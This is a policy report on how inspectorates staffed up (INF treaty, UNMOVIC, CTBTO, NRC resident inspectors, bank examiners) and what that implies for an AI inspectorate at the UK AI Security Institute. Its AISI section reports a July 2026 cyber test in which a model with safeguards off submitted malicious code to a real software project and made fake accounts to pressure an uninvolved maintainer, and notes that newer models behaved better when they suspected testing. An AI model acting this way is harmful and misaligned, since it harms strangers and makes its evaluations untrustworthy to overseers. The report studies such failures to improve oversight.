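Lajoie considered these practice inspections the most useful training. They took place at the 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe that Soviet inspectors would have the right to visit. A small group of officers planned the exercise in three weeks. During each visit, the inspecting team spoke Russian and worked from the treaty's site diagrams. Escorts stayed with the team, and controllers criticised the result. Teams usually inspected each site twice.

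Two of Lajoie's colonels advised him to postpone the mock inspections. Several team chiefs could not attend, and the arrangements with the armed services were not ready. Lajoie expected the Senate to approve the treaty within weeks and insisted on starting on 7 April at Greenham Common, an air base in England. Within six weeks nearly all the inspectors and escorts had been through at least one mock inspection, as had the people who ran the bases. The planners had expected to involve several thousand of these base staff. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, said afterwards that it was "in the interest of the United States to make mistakes" before the real visits.

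The teams had practised on American missiles, but they were about to enter Soviet bases that no American official had ever visited. Harahan writes that they grew more tense as July approached.

### The first sixty days

American inspectors landed in Moscow on 1 July 1988. They had 60 days to visit the 130 Soviet sites listed in the treaty and confirm how many missiles, launchers and other listed items each one held. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* reported visits to 16 bases in the first week. Later chapters of the official history on the Federation of American Scientists website record about 50 inspections by the end of July and 114, covering 129 sites, by the end of August. The twenty teams averaged between five and six inspections each, or about one every ten days. An inspection lasted up to 24 hours, and the teams spent much of the remaining time travelling and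 waiting at airports.

The site left out was the missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in the Urals, where the treaty let up to 30 Americans watch the gates day and night for as long as 13 years. The agency hired a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, for most of this work. Five agency officers supervised the post and dealt with the Soviet escorts, and most of the others were civilian specialists from Hughes.

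The agency met its deadline largely by overworking its staff. It was short of support and logistics staff from the start, and 60- to 70-hour weeks were normal in the spring. So many people went abroad during the summer that at times fewer than 15 of its 120 staff were left in Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*. Some inspectors were away from home for two or three months, and McKenna recalled that teams were tired by the end. The Christian Science Monitor's *On-Site Arms Control Verification Proceeds* reported that much of the inspectors' equipment came out of crash development projects. The American escorts also struggled to process five Soviet teams and 30 support staff who arrived in California on a single plane with little notice.

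Congress was more critical than the agency's historian. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991* (1989) found that the country had been "not fully prepared" for the staffing the inspections required. A planned treaty on strategic weapons might open about 2,500 Soviet locations to inspection, compared with some 120 under the INF Treaty, so Congress told the agency to build a database of people with suitable technical or language skills. After the United States had signed several more treaties that included inspections, the agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

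GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) concluded that governments should identify and hire fully trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and provide money for this before ratification. In 1988 the inspection agency had its list of 200 names only about eleven weeks before the treaty took effect, and most of those people still had to be trained. GAO also found the cost hard to establish, because the accounts left out the salaries of full-time military staff. The armed services trained and paid most of the agency's people. The accounts of any government that borrows inspectors from its other departments will similarly understate their cost.

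### UNMOVIC's roster

The United Nations commission for inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes, known as UNMOVIC, trained the people on its list before it had any inspections to send them on, whereas Congress's database was only a list of names. The commission, created by the Security Council in December 1999, kept fewer than 50 professional staff in New York and gave outside experts a general course that lasted about a month.

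In December 2000 the roster had 23 qualified inspectors, and another 58 people were taking the second course (UNMOVIC, 2000). It had 180 experts a year later and about 230 after the fifth course ended in March 2002 (UNMOVIC, 2002). The roster had grown tenfold in about 16 months, with classes of 50 to 60 people.

A month could be enough because the recruits were chosen for their expertise, and the course could concentrate on applying it in Iraq. In *Fifth General Training Course for future UNMOVIC Inspectors* (2002), Hans Blix, who ran the commission, told the students to expect lectures on Iraq's weapons programmes, the results of earlier inspections, inspection tools, their legal rights and duties, and the country's history, culture and religions. More than 80 members of the roster later took practical courses in particular specialties. The commission separately trained some of its own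 staff as possible chief inspectors.

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, and more than 100 inspectors were in Iraq by early 2003. UNMOVIC had roughly two trained people for each one it sent in those first months. A reserve has to be larger than the force it supplies, because some members will be busy, unwell or the wrong kind of specialist when they are needed.

### The CTBTO's surrogate inspectors

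The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has kept a reserve for much longer without ever using it. The people the CTBTO trains are called "surrogate inspectors" because the treaty is not yet in force. Once it is, they would search an area for evidence of a nuclear explosion.

The CTBTO began developing the training in early 1997 and completed its third training cycle in 2021. The roster now has about 170 people, according to the CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*. Member governments nominate them, except for some who are CTBTO staff. To stay on the roster, they must keep their government's backing, refresh their skills and remain physically fit. Newcomers start with an introductory course that lasts about a week and ends with a field exercise. A separate course teaches first aid and work in contaminated areas. Team leaders also practise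 negotiating with the host state over matters such as where to set up their base.

Full rehearsals are rare and expensive. The CTBTO held them in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The third, in Namibia, was set for six weeks from 10 October 2026, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometres and the cost as 150 million Namibian dollars. Smaller exercises took place in between, including in Austria in 2019 and Hungary in 2024.

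| | On-Site Inspection Agency | UNMOVIC roster | CTBTO surrogate inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 200 inspectors by July 1988 | About 230 by March 2002 | About 170 |
| General course | A few weeks at most | About a month | About a week, then further courses |
| Practice | Mock inspections at 31 sites | Practical courses by specialty | Full exercises in 2008, 2014 and 2026, smaller ones between |
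| Who pays them between inspections | Mostly the armed services | Probably their usual employers | Probably their usual employers, except for CTBTO staff |

The last row is partly inference. UNMOVIC paid its staff as UN employees, out of Iraqi oil revenue, but the experts on its roster were not on that staff. The CTBTO's nominees also seem to have jobs at home. Using people who work elsewhere makes a reserve cheap to keep, but the inspectorate then depends on their employers to release them when it needs them.

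UNMOVIC built a larger roster in under two years than the CTBTO has in almost thirty. The CTBTO has no deadline, and its inspectors' skills, like those of IAEA inspectors, probably go out of date slowly. Twelve years between full rehearsals would be far too long for AI, because an inspector who last practised in 2014 would never have seen the chips or training methods that frontier developers use today.

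### Why the INF inspectors were ready in time

The United States could staff its inspections in months mainly because it already employed the people it needed. It had thousands of missile operators, as well as Russian linguists and officers who had served in Moscow, and it could order them to transfer.

The treaty also defined what inspectors had to count, in an annex that listed the missiles, launchers and sites with numbers and dimensions. Lajoie said the missiles had "a very obvious physical signature". At six Soviet sites, a team under Commander John Williams measured one missile, one launcher and one piece of associated equipment chosen at random from each group, and every later team used those figures. Ordinary inspectors then only had to count, measure and compare. They recorded their findings in a signed report, and officials in Washington decided whether the Soviet Union was complying.

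The work was much harder at Votkinsk, where the permitted and banned missiles looked alike. The plant still assembled SS-25 missiles, which the treaty allowed, and the second stage of an SS-25 was within six inches of being identical to that of the banned SS-20. To tell them apart, the Americans used an infrared scanner that measured whatever came out of the gate, and they had the right to look inside a missile's canister eight times a year. They also planned to use an X-ray machine large enough for a rail car.

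Finally, the inspected side had agreed on procedures in advance. American and Soviet delegations met in Moscow, Washington and Vienna between March and May 1988 and settled more than a hundred practical matters, including whether an inspector could carry a notebook, a torch and a compass. Each country was about to host the other's inspectors, so both had an interest in workable rules. The talks did not settle everything. The Soviet side at first said an SS-20 was too unstable to take out of its canister, and only later let the Americans measure and weigh one.

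### Counting chips in a datacenter

Most of these conditions could hold for inspectors who count chips. Governments already employ customs officers, electrical engineers, forensic accountants and security specialists, and some run supercomputers that use the same kinds of chips. These staff would need training closer in length to UNMOVIC's one-month course than to the IAEA's six-month course, because they would be learning to apply skills they already had.

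Inspectors can count chips too, as long as the law requires owners to declare each one by model and serial number. The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles across both sides, while a single site with 100,000 accelerators has about 37 times as many objects to check. Random sampling makes that manageable. Identification is a bigger worry, since the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests that labels and appearance are weak evidence of what a device is. Chip inspectors would face the same problem at ordinary sites that INF inspectors faced at Votkinsk, where they had to tell apart objects that looked alike. They would need a quick way to switch on a sample of chips and verify them.

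Procedures are the easiest condition to meet. A national government can write them into law without negotiating with a rival state, and Avellar and Grunewald have drafted the steps of a visit, though nobody has rehearsed them on a large scale. If the owners' declarations were already in place, a first force of chip counters might be ready in about six months. That is a little longer than Lajoie had, and it would allow for GAO's advice about hiring early.

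### Auditing a training run

Audits do not meet the most important condition, because no government has a corps of engineers who have run frontier training jobs, let alone one it is about to disband. Most people with that experience work for the companies that an auditor would inspect, and a government can't reassign them as the Pentagon could reassign a missile officer. A roster like UNMOVIC's would not solve this problem. Its members stay up to date by keeping their ordinary jobs, and the jobs that keep people most up to date in this field are at the developers.

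AI inspectors also measure something less definite than the length of a missile. Even when a law sets its threshold as an exact number of computing operations, two honest teams can reach different totals, so a team cannot simply take a measurement and sign the report.

An inspectorate could still borrow the American division of labour. Visiting teams would collect logs, checkpoints and records by a fixed procedure, and a small central group of experienced engineers would interpret them, so each engineer could support several teams. Interviews would be harder to divide this way, because a generalist reading from a list of questions may not notice when an answer about a crashed training run makes no sense. The engineers would have to attend at least some interviews, so their number would limit how many audits the inspectorate could do at once.

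The procedures could be ready well before the staff. A government and the developers could agree now on which logs to keep and in what format, how long to store checkpoints, which employees an auditor may question, and what may leave the building. The American talks of 1988 settled similar matters in three meetings of about a week each. The government would need only a few experienced engineers for such talks, and they could then teach the first course, as the INF negotiators did. An inspectorate should therefore recruit these engineers first, and GAO's four to six months is probably too short for them.

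## Nuclear plant and bank supervisors who work inside the firms they oversee

Most IAEA and missile inspectors visit a site and leave, but inspectors in two American systems have permanent desks inside the private firms they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and federal bank supervisors keep teams at the largest banks. Some members of the US Congress want to place government evaluators inside AI companies in much the same way.

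### Why the NRC moved inspectors into the plants

NRC inspectors used to travel to nuclear plants from five regional offices. They spent about 25% of their time on site and the rest preparing for inspections and writing them up, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). In a two-year trial that began in June 1974, two inspectors lived near the plants and covered four sites between them. The commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978.

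A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Recruitment slowed at first, because the response to the accident took up staff. The NRC had wanted 49 residents on site by September 1979 but had 40. By the end of November it had 57 in place and another 60 chosen, and was aiming for 157 within a year.

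The NRC now has 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, according to its *Benchmarking*. Starting in 1988, it had assigned each site one more inspector than the site had reactors (NRC 1999). The minimum is now two per location and the average is 2.1, so most sites with two reactors no longer get three.

Residents walk through the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and take safety complaints from employees, sometimes at night or at weekends. Specialists in areas such as fire protection and cybersecurity still visit from the regional offices. In March 2026 the commissioners approved, with some changes, a staff plan to inspect less. The staff had estimated that the plan and cuts approved earlier would together reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) justified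 the cuts partly on the grounds that the number of potentially serious events a year had fallen by about 60% since 2000. The plan kept both residents at every plant and gave them some of the visiting specialists' work. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners asked for extra training to go with this change.

### Qualifying as a resident inspector

Some resident inspectors come from the US Navy's nuclear programme, some from the industry and some straight from college. They have 24 months to qualify, according to the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), and supervisors can give them credit for what they already know. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) describes the three phases of the training.

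| Phase | Length | What the trainee can do at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | A few weeks | Tour a plant safely, recognise a safety complaint, respond to an emergency |
| Basic | Several months | Carry out limited inspections under supervision and move to a plant |
| Apprentice | The rest of the 24 months, at most | Inspect independently, after a final assessment |

Very little of this training takes place in a classroom. A trainee practises a task with an experienced inspector, asks for an assessment when ready, and is marked either "met standards" or "not ready yet". Before the trainee moves to a plant, a manager watches them carry out routine inspections. For the final assessment, the trainee receives realistic cases 30 to 45 days ahead and defends their handling of the cases to a board of at least three people, most of them current or former inspectors. The NRC's *Resident Inspector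 Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) calls the programme "highly dependent" on its mentors, who need time away from their own inspections to teach.

Apprentices do the everyday work of a resident inspector, under a senior colleague at the same plant, well before they qualify, an arrangement that would be useful for a new inspectorate. The NRC gets some useful work from a recruit within a year, though full qualification can take two.

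Regulators can struggle to keep track of which staff have qualified. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) looked for the records of 148 staff in posts that require a qualification. It found records for 85 in the agency's two main systems, and managers produced records for another 15. Of the remaining 48, 41 were still in training, and nobody could find records for the other seven. An earlier inquiry by the same office had found resident inspectors in one region inspecting spent-fuel stores without the proper qualification.

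### Tour limits and empty posts

Resident inspectors live near the plant and see the same managers every day, so the NRC tries to limit their personal ties to plant staff. It discourages them from going to social events that plant employees attend, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff. It also limits how long they can stay at a plant. The limit was once five years, and the NRC (1997) said this appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective. The limit later rose to seven years, and then to ten in September 2025.

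The latest change was meant to make recruitment easier. Hanson (2025) explained in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the limit makes the posts hard to fill because it forces residents to move house. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) also opened the job to physical scientists as well as engineers, and let residents work from home for up to three years after a tour so that they don't have to move immediately.

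Aird (2025), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024*, counted nine resident offices that were less than 90% staffed. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, counted seven, or about one in eight. A single departure matters in offices this small. If one of two posts is empty for ten weeks, the office's average staffing for the year falls to about 90%.

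Turnover across the whole agency has become a bigger worry. In fiscal year 2023 the NRC wanted to hire 400 people to handle an expected rush of reactor applications. It hired 281 and lost 199, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024). Hiring took 148 days on average, compared with 101 in the rest of the federal government, even though the NRC is exempt from many federal hiring rules. In fiscal year 2025 the NRC hired 117 people and lost 290, and in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026 it hired 10 and lost 173. One NRC list of staff on leave before their departure includes six senior resident inspectors from a single region.

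### How bank examiners qualify and work

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Many of their examiners join soon after university, with degrees in finance, accounting or economics. Recruits alternate between classes and real examinations. They start with small jobs, such as reviewing a sample of loans under a senior examiner, and work up to larger parts of the bank. At the end of their training, they take a test to earn a commission, which qualifies them to lead an examination.

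Bank examiners typically take three to five years to earn a commission, longer than it takes to train an NRC resident or an IAEA inspector, partly because the bank agencies start with graduates and the IAEA does not. A newly commissioned examiner still has to get to know a large bank. FDIC officials in New York said this takes at least six months for one institution, according to the agency's report on Signature Bank, which bankregblog quotes.

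At the largest banks, an examiner-in-charge leads a team that works there all year. Its members specialise in areas such as lending, trading, computer systems or compliance. They read the bank's internal management reports, meet its managers and internal auditors regularly, and study one part of the business at a time. They report problems to the bank in writing and check whether it has fixed them. The OCC moves its examiners-in-charge to another bank after about five years.

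These teams can be large. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that about 40 Federal Reserve examiners and 70 OCC staff worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them sat in the investment office whose derivatives trades cost the bank about $6 billion that year. A permanent team can miss the part of the firm that matters most if none of its members work there.

### Higher pay for financial regulators

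After hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s, a 1989 law let the federal bank regulators set their own pay outside the standard civil-service scale. It also required the agencies to keep their pay comparable so that they would not bid examiners away from one another. The Securities and Exchange Commission got similar freedom in 2002. Examiners on these scales earn well above the normal government rate, though senior people can earn far more at a bank.

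It is hard to tell how much the higher pay has helped. Turnover at the Securities and Exchange Commission fell after 2002, but Wall Street was also hiring less at the time. The FDIC's New York region had 61 posts for examiners of large banks, and from 2020 an average of 40% of them were vacant or filled by temporary staff, despite the higher pay scale. Officials blamed the cost of living in New York and competition from other employers, among other things. Higher pay is probably necessary in a city where the industry pays so well, but it was not enough to fill these posts.

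### Examiners who go to work for banks

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large collection of public CVs from federal and state bank regulators to study moves between regulators and banks. It found that more examiners left for banks during periods of intense enforcement. This is evidence against the common fear that examiners go easy on a bank because they hope it will hire them. If leniency were the way to get a bank job, fewer examiners should leave for banks when their agencies are being strict. The paper suggests that banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when regulators are enforcing them.

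CVs show when people moved, but not how any one examiner treated a future employer, so averages could still hide some favours. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examines their behaviour more directly. State and federal examiners take turns examining some American banks on a schedule fixed in advance, and the paper compares the ratings that the two gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The paper found no sign that the prospect of bank jobs explained the states' leniency. State agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources also played some part.

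Shive and Forster found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) that financial firms tended to take less risk after hiring former regulators, which fits the idea that the firms hired them for their expertise.

Other evidence does show that future jobs can affect how officials behave today. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, examines federal pay records under a rule that restricts what officials can do after leaving government once their salary passes a certain level. Salaries bunch just below that level, especially at agencies that deal with high-paying industries, which suggests that some officials give up a raise to protect their job prospects outside government. These officials also issued fewer and less costly rules. The study covered regulators in general, though, and writing rules is different from examining a bank.

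Lucca and colleagues found that regulators lose more people to the private sector during booms, and that better-educated staff had become particularly hard to keep. These may be the more practical findings for a government hiring AI specialists.

### Two bank failures in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its depositors, many of them technology companies, then rushed to withdraw their money. Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review that blamed the bank's managers first. The review also found that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they found.

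According to the review, the Federal Reserve's supervisory workforce shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while banking sector assets grew by 37%. But more examiners would not have helped much if they had spent their time on the same things as the existing staff. Examiners had already found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. According to testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), examiners already had plenty of tools and needed to focus on the core financial risks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) similarly recommended guidance that would have examiners look at future risks as well as current financial indicators.

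Signature Bank in New York failed two days later, and there the link with staffing was much more direct. The FDIC had a dedicated team for the bank but could not keep it full. It advertised the job of examiner-in-charge twice in late 2021 and early 2022 and found no qualified applicant. After 24 of 36 targeted reviews, it took 100 days or more to send the bank its findings, when the norm was 50 to 60 days, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2023). BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC Says Signature Oversight Hampered by Lack of New York Staff* reported the FDIC's own conclusion that the vacancies and the team's skills had "slowed earlier identification and reporting" of the bank's weaknesses. The agency's inspector general (FDIC OIG) told it to rethink how it attracts and keeps examiners, and still lists that recommendation as open.

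### Familiarity and independence

Residents have the advantage of spending more time at one site. A visiting inspector who spends a quarter of the working year at plants, divided among several, sees few ordinary days at any one of them. A resident sees how operators behave when they don't expect an inspection, and employees with a complaint know whom to approach. An examiner also needs six months to learn a large bank, so whenever a temporary examiner leaves, the replacement has to start over.

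Still, resident inspectors can get used to conditions that would alarm an outsider. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over years, while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to find out why it had missed the dangers before the 2008 crisis. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and to their own superiors. One employee said the signs of capture had appeared within three weeks.

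Nobody seems to have compared sites that have resident inspectors with similar sites that inspectors only visit. The NRC's belief in limiting how long residents stay at one site rests largely on its own judgement, and other agencies have decided differently. The Department of Energy has no limit for its site inspectors, most of whom stay at one facility for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, abolished its limit in 2022 because it thought filling the posts mattered more than limiting stays.

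That seems a reasonable choice when the post would otherwise go unfilled. The bank studies suggest that leniency has more to do with an agency's resources and priorities than with examiners' career plans. A second opinion from outside could correct some of that leniency without forcing anyone to move. Both systems already provide one, the NRC through its visiting specialists and the Federal Reserve by comparing large banks with one another.

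### A resident team in an AI company

A resident team makes particular sense for AI because training runs are short. If an AI company takes as long to understand as a large bank, a visiting team that arrived at the start of a three-month run would still be learning how the company works when the run ended. Residents would already know which logs to trust and which engineers to ask. They would need to be based in the developer's offices, where the engineers and records are, and visit the datacenters from there.

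The team would need at least two people and a trained replacement, since a team of two would lose half its staff if one person left. The NRC's phased training would suit them better than the three to five years it takes to train a bank examiner, because much of the technical material would be out of date by the end. But the NRC's approach depends on mentors, so the first pair, an engineer and an inspector from an older inspectorate, would need time set aside to teach the next recruits.

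Rotating residents would be harder than at nuclear plants. There are only a few frontier developers, and a resident who moved from one to another would bring knowledge of the first firm's methods that would be valuable to a competitor. It would be safer to move people back to a central office for a year or so between postings. Relocation, the main problem for the NRC, would rarely be necessary because many of the American developers are in or near San Francisco. But the government would be hiring in an expensive city where the industry wants the same people, a problem the FDIC has in New York. It would also be recruiting during a boom, when regulators find it hardest to keep staff.

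The rules of access would matter as much as the people. JPMorgan's losses came from an office where no examiner sat, so resident inspectors at AI companies would need the right to look into any project, including unannounced ones. They would also need someone outside the company who must act on their reports by a fixed date. Silicon Valley Bank stayed open with 31 unresolved findings, and the FDIC often took so long to send Signature Bank a letter that an AI company could finish training a model in the meantime.

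## The UK AI Security Institute

Governments employ few people who could serve as resident engineers at frontier AI developers, though the UK has more than most. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs over 100 technical staff. *Director AISI*, a Civil Service advertisement for one of the institute's two top jobs, describes them as the world's largest government technical team for AI safety and security. They evaluate models that developers voluntarily let them test, often before release.

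### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as a taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. The government soon appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

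| Date | Technical staff | All staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Not given | Not given | £100 million to start the taskforce |
| August 2025 | About 90 | About 250 | Not given |
| Probably early 2026 | Over 100 | About 200 | Not given |
| October 2026 | Not given | Not given | £120 million extra |
| Late 2026 | "100+" | Not given | £66 million a year |

The technical figures count researchers and engineers. The totals also include staff who work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. If both totals are right and cover the same categories of staff, the institute shrank by about 50 people while its technical staff grew. The earlier total of 250 may instead include contractors or staff on loan whom the later total excludes.

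For an inspectorate, the number of technical staff matters more. It rose from almost zero in mid-2023 to about 90 two years later, or by roughly 40 people a year. Growth seems to have slowed since, although "100+" could mean well over 100.

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. That is about £330,000 for each of 200 staff, and it has to cover research costs as well as pay. The Institute also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Spread over three years, this would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

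### Hiring outside the normal rules

The institute describes itself as a "startup in the government", and it recruits more like a company than a ministry. British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time, but the AI specialists the institute wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. In 2024 it asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the institute avoided this slow process.

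The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. Normally a department requests exemptions for senior posts one person at a time. The Commission instead tried "class approvals", which exempted a set number of posts of a given type before the institute had chosen who would fill them. In return, the institute had to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission started with a small number of posts, increased it as the reports came in, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

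The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 hires of this kind that the institute reported between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is director level in the civil service, yet seven of the 15 job titles included "engineer" or "engineering". Others included a head of alignment (the study of whether AI systems behave as intended) and a chief information security officer. The list excludes lower pay bands, so the total number of exceptions was probably larger.

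All 15 were temporary appointments of 24 months, which would suit an inspectorate badly. The NRC gives its resident inspectors 24 months to qualify, so an AI inspector on these terms could reach full competence just as the contract ended. If all 100 or so technical staff served a single two-year term, the institute would have to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size. Renewals or permanent posts would solve this, but the Commission treats exceptions as a way to get scarce skills for a fixed period, and a permanent post would normally require the open competition that the institute was trying to avoid.

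A second difficulty is getting security clearance for foreign recruits. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, which gives it access to engineers from American companies. Its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. But some posts need security vetting, and the ordinary levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. An engineer who moved from California for a two-year appointment might not become eligible until the appointment ended. This may not matter for staff who test chatbots, but inspectors who use intelligence reports, or who visit a datacenter that also serves the military, would probably need clearance from the start.

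The institute also found its leaders outside the civil service. Henry de Zoete, its director, is a former technology investor who had advised a prime minister on AI. One research director runs a laboratory at Oxford and the other came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and is now its part-time vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). People with such backgrounds can get developers to return their calls. Hiring them also exposes a regulator to suspicion that it is too close to the companies, so an inspectorate would need rules about which former employers they could inspect.

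### What the evaluators have done

The institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer to an MP (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That is a little more than one a month. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a government spokesperson (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

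Developers did not always cooperate this well. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, despite the companies' agreement at Bletchley Park. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that has changed for every developer. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models early, the minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

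Much of the testing runs on Inspect, software that the institute wrote and released for free. An evaluator defines a task, connects a model and any tools it may use, and sets a rule for scoring the result. Inspect then runs the task as many times as needed and logs each step. Another team can repeat the test on another model and compare the logs. Inspect partly serves the purpose that a standard measuring procedure serves for IAEA inspectors, because it lets a newcomer run a test that a more experienced colleague designed.

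The institute's published results are mostly about what models can do. In its first trends report, the institute found that AI had surpassed human experts on some tests in biology, chemistry and cyber-security. It also reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. In another study, it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies run themselves. On cyber tasks, it found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

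Evaluators also try to break a model's safeguards and tell the developer how they did it. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This resembles an inspector reporting a fault, except that OpenAI could decide what to fix.

### The July 2026 cyber test

In July 2026, evaluators at the institute tested how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a cyber exercise, with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet connection on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who was not part of the test. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

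The institute then replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise did not make it attack less often. When asked separately about the same situation, the model often answered that an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

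Testing without safeguards lets evaluators measure what a model could do for someone who had got round them, and a live internet connection makes the task more realistic. But in this exercise the combination left the model's own judgement as one of the few things protecting strangers on the internet, and the replays suggest that better instructions would not have fixed this. A safer set-up would put copies of the necessary websites on a closed network, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses, and have someone watching who can stop the run. Building such an environment takes network and security engineers, and a testing body needs them as much as it needs people who can write hard tasks.

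The incident would be more awkward for an inspectorate than for a research institute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules, including weak controls on how companies contain models during development. An inspector who enforces such controls will be asked about the institute's own. Someone outside the testing team should therefore check the set-up before a dangerous test and have the authority to refuse it.

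### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that helps to build AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

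In the first passage, the directors told Burnham that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second, they concluded, again with a warning about uncertainty, that if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, and serious harm could follow.

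A minister can act on a warning like this only if somebody in government can judge it. The institute's staff can, but they are poorly placed to check it because the evidence is in the company's internal records. Tests of a finished model do not show how much of a company's research is now done by AI, or how soon the next model will arrive. At the same hearing Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's recent report on the company's use of AI.

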